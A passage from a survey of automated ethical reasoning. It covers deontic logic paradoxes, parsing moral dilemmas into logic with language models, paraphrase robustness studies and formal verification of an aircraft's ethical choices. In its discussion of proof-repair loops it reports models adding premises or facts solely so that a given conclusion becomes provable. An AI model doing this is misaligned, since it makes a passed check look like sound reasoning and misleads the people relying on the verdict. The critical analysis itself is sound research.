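The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the formalizer can put the obligation operator around a whole conditional or only around its second half. Sentences 1 and 4 become `O go` and `not go`. The table gives the four ways to write the other two.

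| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Status of telling them |
|---|---|---|
| `O(go -> tell)` | `not go -> O(not tell)` | Obligatory and forbidden: a contradiction |
| `O(go -> tell)` | `O(not go -> not tell)` | Obligatory |
| `go -> O tell` | `not go -> O(not tell)` | Forbidden |
| `go -> O tell` | `O(not go -> not tell)` | Undecided |

The top row follows the English wording most closely. By K, `O go` and `O(go -> tell)` give `O tell`. Because Jones stays at home, `O(not tell)` also follows, and NC rules out having both.

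The other rows are consistent but make at least one sentence redundant. `O go` already implies `O(not go -> not tell)`, because "go" implies that if he doesn't go, anything is true. For the same reason, it implies `O(not go -> tell)`, so this way of writing sentence 3 cannot distinguish Chisholm's advice from its opposite. Likewise, `go -> O tell` follows from `not go`.

A consistency check would reject only the top row. The other three sets of formulas would pass, each with a different result. Almost all logicians now accept that standard deontic logic cannot faithfully express sentence 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the obligation operator, the conditional or the treatment of time.

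### Obligations relative to a context

The most influential repair replaces O with a two-place operator, O{A|B}, meaning that A is obligatory in context B. On one common account, worlds are ranked from best to worst, and O{A|B} is true if A is true at all the best worlds where B is true. An unconditional obligation is one whose context is empty. For Jones, this ranking works:

```
best:    he goes and tells them
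         he goes and doesn't tell them
         he doesn't go and doesn't tell them
worst:   he doesn't go and tells them
```

He goes in the best world, so sentence 1 is true. He tells them in the best world where he goes and doesn't tell them in the best world where he doesn't go, so sentences 2 and 3 are also true. Sentence 4 concerns which world is actual and doesn't affect the ranking. The sentences are also independent. For example, swapping the bottom two worlds makes sentence 3 false and leaves the others true.

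With the repair, the choice is no longer where to put the operator but what to include in the context B. When B is empty, Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. When B is "he doesn't go", he ought not to tell them. A reasoner that must give a single verdict needs a rule for choosing between the two. Applying every conditional obligation whose context is true gives "don't tell", while following the chain from "he ought to go" gives "tell". Accepting both rules without restriction brings back the contradiction.

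One compromise is to move a fact into the context only once it is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. If the last bus has left, Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. If he is sitting on the sofa at noon and can still go, he ought to go and to tell them that he is coming. Writing "Jones can't go" instead of "Jones won't go" can therefore reverse the verdict, though a hurried witness might use either phrase.

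The logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones, on which Singh built, has a separate operator for each answer, one for the ideal obligation and one for the actual obligation given the alternatives still open. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their version immune to paradoxes like Chisholm's. It does avoid the contradiction, but somebody must still specify which alternatives are open.

Adding a fact can make a verdict disappear. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), an obligation follows only if it is consistent with the facts entered. In one of its examples, a manager ought to review a budget, and ought not to submit it if she hasn't reviewed it. Once the formalizer enters that she did not review it, the program derives the duty not to submit but no longer derives the duty to review. The same happens with the "gentle murder" puzzle, in which anyone who kills ought to kill gently. If the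 user enters the killing as a fact, the logic yields the duty to kill gently, but the user must leave that fact out to find out whether the killing was wrong.

### Extra details in the context

The two-place operator allows exceptions to Ana's obligation to keep her promise. `O{meet Ben | promised}` and `O{help | promised and cyclist hurt}` can both be true, because the best worlds where she promised contain no accident. The logic does not automatically carry an obligation over to a more detailed context. But if the parser leaves the accident out of B, the reasoner returns "meet Ben" with no sign that anything is missing.

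Adding an irrelevant detail to a description should not change the verdict. Under a single ranking of all worlds, the verdict stays the same if the detail holds in at least one of the best worlds that fit the original description. Suppose Ana meets Ben in all the best worlds where she promised, and a red bicycle passes in at least one of them. The best worlds with both the promise and the bicycle are then among the best worlds with the promise, so she meets Ben in all of them. Adding the accident does not meet the condition, because none of the best worlds where she promised contains an accident.

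To use this argument, a program that works from a list of norms needs a premise that the red bicycle is compatible with the best outcome. Nobody will write such a premise for every colour, passer-by and change in the weather. The alternative is a default rule that applies an obligation unless something overrides it, but then the designer has to list what can override the obligation.

### Changing the logic in an automated pipeline

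The choice of logic also affects how well a language model can act as the parser. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested this with 103 short arguments, each with a premise, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. Forty-seven concern bioethics, and the rest cover classical logic, common sense, default reasoning, and terms such as "must" and "may".

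A language model translated each argument into formulas, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. When a proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times. The models were GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both long outdated by 2026. Farjami and colleagues kept the prompts for analysing the English text the same and varied the logic among four options: first-order logic (which has no built-in notion of obligation), standard deontic logic, a two-place logic based on ranked worlds, and Carmo and Jones's logic.

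The table gives the share of arguments with a successful proof, with GPT-4o's figure before DeepSeek's.

| Logic | All (103) | Common sense (10) | Bioethics (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 40% / 43% | 80% / 90% | 13% / 15% |
| Standard deontic | 78% / 77% | 50% / 70% | 77% / 68% |
| Two-place, ranked worlds | 51% / 60% | 60% / 70% | 38% / 53% |
| Carmo and Jones | 75% / 61% | 50% / 40% | 83% / 66% |

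In bioethics, a built-in obligation operator gives both models a large advantage. First-order logic can treat "is a reason for" as a predicate, but it doesn't connect having a reason to being obliged, so the model must supply that connection. However, the richer notation led to more syntax errors, which appeared in 19% of DeepSeek's attempts in Carmo and Jones's logic, compared with 4% in first-order logic.

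The common-sense arguments come closest to testing a change of wording, because they depend on recognising that two expressions mean the same thing, such as "killing is wrong" and "one shall not kill". First-order logic did best on these arguments, but with only ten cases, the difference between 90% and 70% is two arguments. This is weak evidence that deontic notation makes synonyms harder to handle. The result does show that a logic suited to ethical reasoning does not by itself make a parser better at recognising paraphrases.

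The success rates are also weak evidence that the pipeline would reach the right verdict, because the conclusion is given in advance and the model may rewrite the explanation until the proof works. In one example, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the given conclusion is that you ought to give it. Only the pipeline with Carmo and Jones's logic found a proof, after GPT-4o added a sentence stating that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. That sentence may be true, but it assumes an answer to the moral question that the proof was supposed to settle. The same procedure might also produce a sentence that supports the opposite conclusion.

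### Logics that keep equivalent statements apart

Some logicians deliberately design logics in which equivalent statements cannot always be substituted for each other. They call an operator hyperintensional if replacing a statement under it with an equivalent one can change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the term to Cresswell in 1975. Belief is the clearest example. Many doctors believe that certain lung cancer patients should have surgery with a 90% one-month survival rate, but not that they should have surgery with a 10% one-month mortality rate.

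Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, explain this by what each statement is about. The doctors understand both statements and could easily work out that they are equivalent, but only one of the statements makes them think about death. The logic represents an agent's mind as a collection of memory cells, each of which combines a set of worlds with a topic:

The agent actively believes p if p is true at every world in the active cell and the topic of p is part of that cell's topic.

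The agent passively believes p if
    p is true at every world that belongs to all the cells, and
    the topic of p is part of all the cells' topics combined.
```

Active beliefs are those in working memory, and passive beliefs are those in long-term memory. If a doctor's active cell is about survival, the doctor actively believes the statement about survival but not the equivalent one about mortality. The doctor can still passively believe that the two are equivalent. Neighbourhood semantics cannot represent this difference in active belief, because it treats statements true at the same worlds alike.

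The logic still absorbs some rewording. Words such as "and" and "not" add no topic, so an agent who actively believes that John is tall and handsome also actively believes that he is handsome and tall. Whether a framing effect is possible can therefore depend on the choice of basic statements. If a formalizer writes "dies" as `not survives`, then "he does not die" and "he survives" have the same topic, and the logic predicts no framing effect. If "dies" is a separate statement with its own topic, a framing effect is possible. Berto and Özgün note that effects of word order or emphasis may need a different model.

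The claim that obligation is also hyperintensional is more controversial. Faroldi (2019), in *Deontic modals and hyperintensionality*, argues for it, partly because treating obligation this way would solve many of the paradoxes of deontic logic. For example, "help the cyclist" is logically equivalent to "help the cyclist and insult him, or help the cyclist and don't insult him". Standard deontic logic treats the two commands as the same, but the longer one seems to offer insulting him as an option. The philosopher Kit Fine distinguishes them by which actions exactly comply with each. Helping the cyclist and insulting him exactly complies only with the longer command.

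Justification logic records the source of each obligation. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) reports that Ross's paradox disappears in this logic "under a plausible set-up". As part of that set-up, the formalizer lists the logical axioms that automatically carry a normative justification.

These logics help with commands that offer options, but they are a poor default for a program meant to be robust to framing. Whenever they distinguish between equivalent statements, a parser can accidentally change the verdict by producing one instead of the other. A designer who uses one of these logics should be able to justify each distinction by a difference in which acts are permitted. Where the permitted acts are the same, as when the same conjuncts appear in a different order, the standard rule of substituting equivalent statements is safer, and a solver can check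 the equivalence.

Berto and Özgün's logic is useful when a person's framed belief is part of the case. Suppose a surgeon mentions only the 90% survival rate, and a patient agrees to an operation without thinking about dying. Whether the patient gave informed consent may depend on that choice of words, so a reasoner that treated "believes that 90% survive" and "believes that 10% die" as the same fact would miss a morally relevant difference. The two approaches can be combined by placing the belief operator inside the obligation operator. The duty to make sure the patient is aware of the mortality rate then stays distinct from the duty to make sure the patient is aware of the survival rate, while the obligation operator still allows ordinary logical rewording of the surgeon's duty.

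## How parsers turn a description into logical form, and how stable they are

A logic that treats equivalent statements alike still needs a parser to produce those statements from ordinary language, and the parser has to make choices that the description doesn't settle.

### One dilemma, two logical forms

In 1999 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron used roughly this dilemma. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine, and you learn that a second camp has even more refugees. If you redirect the convoy, you will save 1,000 people in the second camp, but 100 in the first will die. You cannot use airplanes. Do you redirect the convoy?

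The parser has to choose which people and acts to name. It can record the 1,000 people as one group with a size, which suits a reasoner that adds up lives, or as separate people with rights. It can describe the act as giving an order, redirecting some trucks, or withholding food from the first camp. It also has to determine whether letting the convoy drive on counts as an act.

The choice of predicates matters just as much. Here are two logical forms that a careful person might write:

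```
Form A:  option(redirect)
         option(do_nothing)
         causes(redirect,   deaths(camp1, 100))
         causes(do_nothing, deaths(camp2, 1000))

Form B:  option(feed(camp1))
         option(feed(camp2))
         saves(feed(camp1), 100)
         saves(feed(camp2), 1000)
```

Suppose the reasoner has a rule against causing deaths. Given Form A, it forbids both options, unless it makes an exception for doing nothing, in which case it forbids only redirecting. Form B contains nothing the rule could forbid, so a reasoner that then compares numbers would feed the second camp.

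The forms also differ in what they leave out. Form B omits that the convoy is already on its way to the first camp. Some people would call that a detail, while others would say it gives the people there a claim to the food. Both forms omit the sentence about airplanes. That sentence rules out feeding both camps, so without it a reasoner that searches for further options might suggest an airlift.

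Finally, the parser adds facts. Form A states that the 1,000 people will die if nobody acts, which the description only implies. Neither form states that food keeps starving people alive or that death is bad, so those claims have to come from the background facts and the rules.

### From hand coding to simplified English

For a long time researchers made these choices themselves and entered the results by hand. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) object in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* that hand coding is slow and invites "tailorability", meaning that researchers may choose a representation because it makes a particular example work. Their program, MoralDM, models how people decide dilemmas like the one about the convoy. It takes its cases from a grammar-based parser called EA NLU.

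A person first rewrites the dilemma in simplified English, which restricts the grammar but not the vocabulary. EA NLU then parses each sentence, looks up the possible meanings of its words in a large database of everyday knowledge, and combines these meanings into logical statements. For the convoy dilemma, the statements describe a choice between giving the order and doing nothing, and the consequences of each.

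MoralDM scores the order at 900 and doing nothing at -900. It would normally pick the higher score, but it makes an exception for sacred values, which people refuse to trade off regardless of the numbers. Causing someone's death violates such a value, so the program treats the two scores as roughly equal and chooses to do nothing, as participants in the original experiment tended to do. The intended rule is clear, but the published formulas don't quite produce this step. Two scores can count as close only if they differ by no more than the larger of them, and 900 and -900 differ by 1,800.

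The verdict therefore depends on a causal link between the order and the deaths, and the person who writes the simplified text decides how to express that link. Tomai and Forbus (2009) use another dilemma as their example in *EA NLU*, in which a dam endangers 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but would wipe out two species downstream. The table compares the published wording of both dilemmas with the simplified text.

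| Case | Published wording | Simplified English |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 100 people "will die as a result" | "The order will cause 100 people to die" |
| Dam, 20 species | "threatened with extinction" | "will be extinct" |
| Dam, 2 species | "will become extinct because of the changing water level" | "The opening would cause 2 species of fish to be extinct" |

The change to the convoy text is small, because "as a result" already expresses a cause. The dam text now presents a threat as a certainty and no longer mentions that the dam would open for only a month each year. Tomai and Forbus explain that they left out details with no direct effect on MoralDM's understanding of the situation. This is sensible, but it means they used their knowledge of the reasoner to choose which facts to include.

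EA NLU itself has to choose between word meanings. Its database entries for "save" include saving a computer file, rescuing someone and keeping something. In the first tests, the program listed such ambiguities and the experimenter resolved them by hand. MoralDM then matched the human decision in all eight dilemmas. This is encouraging, but resolving ambiguities by hand also leaves room for tailoring.

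Tomai and Forbus later let the program settle the ambiguities in four of the dilemmas. It searched for a combination of meanings that would supply the facts MoralDM needs, such as what the options are and what each one causes. It found a usable combination for all four texts. The most ambiguous text allowed about 694 million combinations, and the program found a usable one after about 83,000 assumptions. The method is efficient because it ignores differences in meaning that MoralDM doesn't use. But because it chooses whichever reading supplies the facts the moral rules need, it might find a choice between acting and not acting in a text that doesn't really pose one.

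Simplified English makes parsing more predictable because it allows few ways to phrase each fact. But the person who rewrites the dilemma still has to choose among them, so the sensitivity to wording moves from the parser to the rewriting.

### Logic-Explainer

Language models can read unrestricted text, so nobody has to simplify it first. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 81 papers, defines autoformalization as automatic translation into a formal reasoning language, with the result equivalent to the text by some stated criterion. It notes that one text can have several correct translations, which differ in names, structure or level of abstraction. The criterion should preserve the aspects of meaning that matter for the task. For a moral dilemma, choosing the criterion therefore means deciding which facts are morally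 relevant.

An early example of such a pipeline for ethical text is Logic-Explainer, which Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built with GPT-3.5, a model that is long outdated. Its input is a sentence about a wrong act, such as "I crushed the frog". Its task is to explain which of six norms the act violates: care, fairness, authority, sanctity, loyalty or liberty. It works in five steps:

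1. A labelling program marks who acts, what they do and whom or what they do it to.
2. GPT-3.5 writes an explanation in English and guesses which norm the act violates.
3. GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into rules in Prolog, a logic programming language.
4. A solver tries to prove each possible violation from these rules and keeps the best proof.
5. If the proof agrees with the guess, the program accepts the explanation and drops any sentence that the proof didn't use. Otherwise it asks GPT-3.5 for missing facts, has it guess again, and returns to step 3.

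For the frog, the solver has roughly the following material, where `a :- b` means "a if b":

```
Fixed rule:      violates_care(X, Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).

From GPT-3.5:    compression(X)   :- crush(X).
                 pushing_force(X) :- compression(X).
                 animal(Y)        :- frog(Y).

From the text:   crush(action1).    frog(patient1).
```

Nothing here states that crushing is a physical harm, so ordinary Prolog would fail. Logic-Explainer uses a solver called NLProlog, which also accepts predicates with similar names. It represents each name as a list of numbers derived from how words occur together in text, and scores how close two lists are. "Physical harm" scores 0.672 with "crush", 0.776 with "compression" and 0.823 with "pushing force". The solver accepts matches above 0.5, multiplies the scores along the proof and rejects any proof whose product is below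 0.13. Here it uses the match with "pushing force".

This tolerance helps with synonyms, because a proof can still succeed when GPT-3.5 writes "squash" instead of "crush". But it also loses distinctions. If someone nudges a frog off a road to save its life and GPT-3.5 describes the nudge as a pushing force, the solver could prove that the nudge was a physical harm, with the same score of 0.823.

A proof published by Quan and colleagues shows how loose the matching can be. It concerns somebody who lifted their parents' credit cards. GPT-3.5 supplied a premise about lifting a credit card without permission, and the solver matched this to the phrase "their credit cards" with a score of 0.81. The proof uses only that phrase from the description of the act, not the verb "lifted". A sentence about returning the cards would contain the same phrase, although GPT-3.5 would probably not have written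 the same premise for it.

### Searching for missing facts

When the solver finds no suitable proof, Logic-Explainer keeps the useful facts and prompts GPT-3.5 for missing ones that would entail the guessed violation. In one example, the sentence is "I left from the prison without checking out", and the guess is a violation of authority. The first explanation contained only general remarks about prisons and checking out, which didn't entail the violation. GPT-3.5 then added that leaving a prison without permission breaks its rules and is a form of disobedience towards the guards, which allowed the solver to complete the proof.

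The sentence doesn't state that the speaker was a prisoner or lacked permission to go. A visitor or a plumber who forgot to sign out could say the same thing. GPT-3.5 may well have chosen the most likely reading, but the search is only for facts that support its guess, so nothing prompts the model to consider the plumber. A parser that fills gaps this way can determine the verdict by adding a fact missing from the description.

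Quan and colleagues tested the program on 166 easy and 145 hard sentences from a dataset of everyday moral judgements. They call an explanation valid if the solver proves the violation that the language model guessed. The score for naming the right norm, from 0 to 100, compares the guess with human annotators' labels. The baseline is GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step without a solver.

| | Valid explanations, easy / hard | Score for naming the norm, easy / hard |
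|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 22.9% / 10.3% | 54.5 / 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no refinement | 40.4% / 31.7% | 52.8 / 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three rounds | 65.1% / 55.2% | 57.6 / 58.6 |
| People | not tested | 85.1 / 83.4 |

The refinement loop raised the share of logically valid explanations by about 24 percentage points in each group, but it improved their correctness much less, raising the score for naming the norm by 4.8 points on the easy sentences and 0.3 on the hard ones.

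The translation step can introduce errors that a proof doesn't reveal. The prompt that teaches GPT-3.5 the Prolog format translates "Crush is compression" as `crush(X) :- compression(X)`, which means that every compression is a crushing. The main text of the paper has the rule the right way round, but Prolog accepts both versions.

Farjami and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Logic-Explainer, continue this line of work with a pipeline in which they tested four logics in Isabelle. The pipeline keeps the cycle of proof and repair but can express obligations, which Logic-Explainer's simple rules cannot. Isabelle does not accept near matches, so the language model has to write out each link between two words as a premise. This is an improvement because a reader can more easily reject the premise "a pushing force is a physical harm" than a similarity score of 0.823.

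### Rewording mathematical statements

Quan and colleagues gave Logic-Explainer only one wording of each sentence, so their results don't show how stable its translations are. The direct measurements of stability come from mathematics, where language models translate theorems into the languages of theorem provers. Such a translation compiles if the prover accepts it as well formed.

Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each paraphrase problems from two collections by turning their formal statements into English. Both models then translated the paraphrases back into the formal language, and Moore and Shah compared the results with translations of the original English wording. For Lean statements, 37.5% of Claude's first attempts compiled with the original wording, compared with 45.3%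 with GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases and 47.2% with its own. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 9.7% to about 7% with either model's paraphrases.

The same rewording therefore helped one model and hurt the other. Claude may have improved because of how Moore and Shah made the paraphrases. English that a model has derived from a formal statement probably follows that statement's structure more closely than an ordinary person's rewording would, which makes it easier to translate back.

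Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) use a tighter design in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*. They wrote 60 fixed rules that each change one feature of the English but keep its meaning, such as changing "if P then Q" to "whenever P, Q", or "abelian group" to "commutative group". They applied the rules to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 competition problems, and gave each original and its reworded version to the same model. They counted two outputs as agreeing if a program could prove each from the other. The four commercial models gave identical outputs when identical requests were repeated, so chance doesn't explain the differences between their outputs for the original and reworded versions.

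Agreement ranged from 19% to 56% across seven models. Most of the disagreement came from pairs in which at least one output didn't compile. When both compiled, they were usually almost identical in structure. On the undergraduate theorems, models often used names that don't exist in Lean's library, and on the competition problems they more often wrote malformed code.

The level of agreement is uncertain because the published figures don't fit together. Feng and colleagues count a pair as disagreeing whenever one output fails to compile, so agreement cannot exceed the share of pairs in which both compile. For the four commercial models, that share is only 7% to 21% in their appendix, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of figures indicate that failures to compile are the main problem.

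When "if the group has 132 elements then it is not simple" was reworded as "132 elements implies not simple", the model o1 replaced a valid library name with one that doesn't exist. Lean rejects that output, so a user would notice. In another case, "Prove that" became "We show that" in an exercise to show that the remainders on division by n don't form a group under multiplication. A group requires every element to have an inverse.

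For the original wording, the model o3 wrote that no operation could make the remainders a group, which is false because addition does. For the reworded version, it wrote that some remainder has no inverse under multiplication, which is true and is what the exercise means. Feng and colleagues count the change as a failure because the first output matched the reference answer, but the reference evidently contains the same mistake. A test of agreement can show that rewording changed the output, but not which output is faithful.

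### Parsers that restore the expected text

A parser can also be too stable. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested for both too little stability and too much, using proofs. They had two language models each paraphrase 744 problems and their proofs in two styles. They counted an output as correct if it compiled and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two paraphrasing models, judged it faithful to the English. After paraphrasing, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score rose from 1.2% to 12.7% in one of the four styles, while the score of ProofBridge, which was trained to formalize proofs, fell from 21.3% to 17.6% in two. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original competition problems but lower in all four paraphrased styles.

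Gui and colleagues then made small changes that a faithful translation should reflect. They altered a number, reversed a symbol or deleted the justification for a step, even where this made the proof wrong. When they changed "4 = 2²" to "4 = 5²" in one problem, ProofBridge still wrote 2². For five of the seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, an average of only 6.3% of classifiable outputs reflected changes to numbers and symbols in the proof. The rates were higher for the two systems designed for the task, at 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow. The models' outputs reflected changes to the theorem more often than changes to the proof.

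The prompts asked for code that compiles, which encourages a model to repair mistakes, so different instructions might give better results. But a parser that replaces unusual details with familiar ones is a serious problem for a moral reasoner, because many dilemmas resemble famous ones. If a description places a mannequin on the side track instead of a person, a parser trained on thousands of trolley problems may encode a person anyway, making the verdict stable but wrong.

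### From theorems to moral text

All three studies concern mathematics. Failures to compile should matter less for moral text if the parser fills in a short list of predefined predicates, because it then doesn't need to draw on a large library of names. They can still happen, and the pipeline of Farjami and colleagues did produce syntax errors. Better models than those in the three studies are now available, and they probably produce output that compiles more often. A failure to compile is at least visible, so the program can try again.

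Two outputs that both compile may well differ more often in moral text than in mathematics. Mathematicians define "abelian" and "commutative" to mean the same thing, and a prover can confirm that two statements are equivalent. Moral descriptions such as "took", "stole" and "borrowed without asking" overlap in meaning but carry different judgements, and no definition settles when one can replace another. If a parser writes `hurt` for one telling of Ana's story and `badly_hurt` for another, both compile, and no program can decide from the forms alone which is right.

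Renaming a concept was the most damaging kind of change on the competition problems, where only about 5% of pairs agreed, though this rests on 20 pairs. On the undergraduate theorems, rewriting conditionals was the most damaging, with 25% agreement. People often make both kinds of change when they retell a moral case, for example by giving a promise another name or turning "if he doesn't go" into "unless he goes". Whether parsers of moral text are equally sensitive to them is an open question.

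### Rewording people's own dilemmas

Rewording a situation can also change a language model's moral judgement when nothing is translated into logic. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Of about 129,000 judgements, 12.4% differed from the same model's usual verdict on the original post.

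The rewritten posts fall into three groups. Surface changes removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Persuasion changes added a short remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Point-of-view changes retold the post as an ordinary ethical dilemma, in the first or third person, without the forum's jargon. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. Its second column gives the share of original posts on which three identical runs did not all agree.

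| Model | Runs on the original disagree | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface changes have no more effect than chance, since 7.5% is below 8.3%. That comparison slightly understates the effect of surface changes. A post counts towards the 8.3% if any of three runs differs, whereas the other figures, including the 7.5%, come from comparing a single run with the majority verdict. I roughly calculate that chance alone would change about 3% to 6% of verdicts when measured that way, so the surface changes probably had a small effect.

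The point-of-view result is the largest, but the retellings changed more than point of view. The original posts were already in the first person. Retelling them in the first person changed 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling them in the third person changed 27.3%, so most of the effect appeared without a change of person. The first-person version removed the setting of a forum in which strangers assign blame, and the instructions to the models changed to fit. These are still changes in how the story is told and the question is asked, because the conflict stayed the same.

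Some of the persuasion changes add facts as well as framing. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" adds a fact that could reasonably affect blame. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds much less, yet it made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. In one post, a man asks his girlfriend whether she is sure she wants caffeinated tea, because caffeine has often made her anxious. Three of the four models at first found no one at fault. When a sentence asserting his innocence replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic" and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

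Unclear cases were the least stable. Verdicts that blamed only the other person changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for verdicts that blamed everyone. Verdicts that blamed no one also changed often, but the paper gives two different rates for them, 30.2% and 54.0%. Of all the changes, 58% reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

The format of the request also affected verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12.4% because they come from a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, which contains more unstable cases than the full set. Models that reason at length before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts between formats. A designer who rewrites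 a model's instructions may therefore change its judgements without meaning to.

### Translating the answers into logic

In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum look for contradictions within a single ethical theory. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts reflecting duty-based ethics, three reflecting utilitarianism and three reflecting virtue ethics. Three small models answered all 36 prompts. Agents built on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, translated the answers into modal logic, which has operators for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. Nokhiz and colleagues then compared, in pairs, the three answers for each scenario and theory.

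The highest reported contradiction rate, 78% (7 of 9 pairs), comes from the duty-based prompts in one scenario, where a son or daughter lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Over the whole experiment, the paper's tables show contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for duty-based ethics, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics.

Not all of these are failures to handle a rewording. In the case of the mother with dementia, one prompt asks whether lying is morally correct and another asks whether telling the truth is. Those are different acts, so different answers are not surprising.

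The translation into logic also produces some of the conflict. In another scenario, the manager of a public library must choose between funding busy branches and small ones. One answer calls funding the small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which the parser translates as obligatory. A second answer says that funding the busy branches could also be justifiable. If the parser had translated the first answer as permissible, which is at least as close to the text, the two answers would be compatible.

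The predicates vary too, with one for focusing solely on high-traffic branches and another for prioritising them. The listed formulas don't connect these two nearly identical policies, so a solver couldn't detect a contradiction between a claim about one and a claim about the other. The same translation method can therefore miss conflicts in the text as well as report ones that aren't there. The people who checked the pairs could fill such gaps from their own understanding, but an automatic pipeline would need an explicit rule.

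### How a framing reaches the verdict

Together these results suggest how a story's framing could affect a language model's translation, and so the verdict of a formally correct proof. Suppose a parser translates the story about the tea for a reasoner with a rule against overriding another adult's choices. From the original post, the parser might write `asked_if_sure(narrator, girlfriend)`. The rule doesn't apply, so the reasoner finds the question permissible. When the narrator insists on his innocence, the parser might write `overrode_choice(narrator, girlfriend)`, in line with the explanations the models gave. The rule now applies, so the reasoner finds the same question forbidden.

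The reasoner worked correctly both times. The language model made the moral judgement when it selected the predicate, and that judgement then appears in the proof as a fact about the case. Predicates such as `harm`, `disrespect` and `betrayal` are more prone to this than `asked` or `poured`, because they both describe and evaluate an act. Moral rules need some such predicates, so a designer can't ban them.

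A parser might be less sensitive to framing than a model that gives verdicts directly. Its task is to report facts, and a short list of defined predicates leaves it less freedom than an open question about blame. Logic-Explainer lacks this protection because GPT-3.5 guesses the violation before writing any Prolog, and the system then searches for missing facts that support the guess.

The reasoner can also reach the same verdict when the parser's output varies. If the reasoner is deterministic, its verdict can change only when the logical form changes, so the share of changed verdicts can't exceed the share of changed forms. The disagreement that Feng and colleagues measured would then be an upper limit on changed verdicts. The actual share could be much lower, since many differences in form don't affect any rule, but it could be close to the limit in difficult cases, where a single predicate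 decides the verdict.

None of the experiments described here measures how often a parser and an ethical reasoner together would return a different verdict on a reworded dilemma. Moore and Shah, Feng and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues reworded the input to a parser but had no moral rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded moral dilemmas but used no logical form, and Nokhiz and colleagues translated the models' answers, not the dilemmas. MoralDM and Logic-Explainer combine a parser with moral rules, but their reported results cover only one wording of each case.

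## What automatic checks can and cannot prove

A parser can misread a story that the reasoner then handles without a mistake, so designers would like a program that catches the misreading. Formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to establish facts about programs, bear on three different claims:

- The rules have a stated property. For example, the program never chooses a plan that endangers people while a harmless plan is available.
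- Two logical forms are equivalent, meaning that no possible situation makes one true and the other false.
- A logical form is faithful to a text.

Theorem provers and solvers can often settle the claims about rules and about equivalence, because everything they compare is already in a formal language. A claim of faithfulness compares a formal translation with ordinary language, and nobody has a formal definition of what every ordinary sentence means. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling built one of the more reliable checkers of translations, and they concede that no method of this kind can give a formal guarantee. A program can still collect evidence, some of it good, that a translation is faithful.

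### Proving that a program follows its policy

The best-developed proof about ethical rules concerns ETHAN, the program that picks emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves that the aircraft chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, shows in detail what such a proof covers.

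ETHAN has a list of ethical concerns, each with a rank, and violating a concern with a higher rank is worse. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel, and the planning software offers three places to land:

| Landing site | Concerns violated (rank) |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
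| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

ETHAN compares the worst violations first, which rules out the field with people. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also violates a concern of rank 3, so ETHAN lands on the road.

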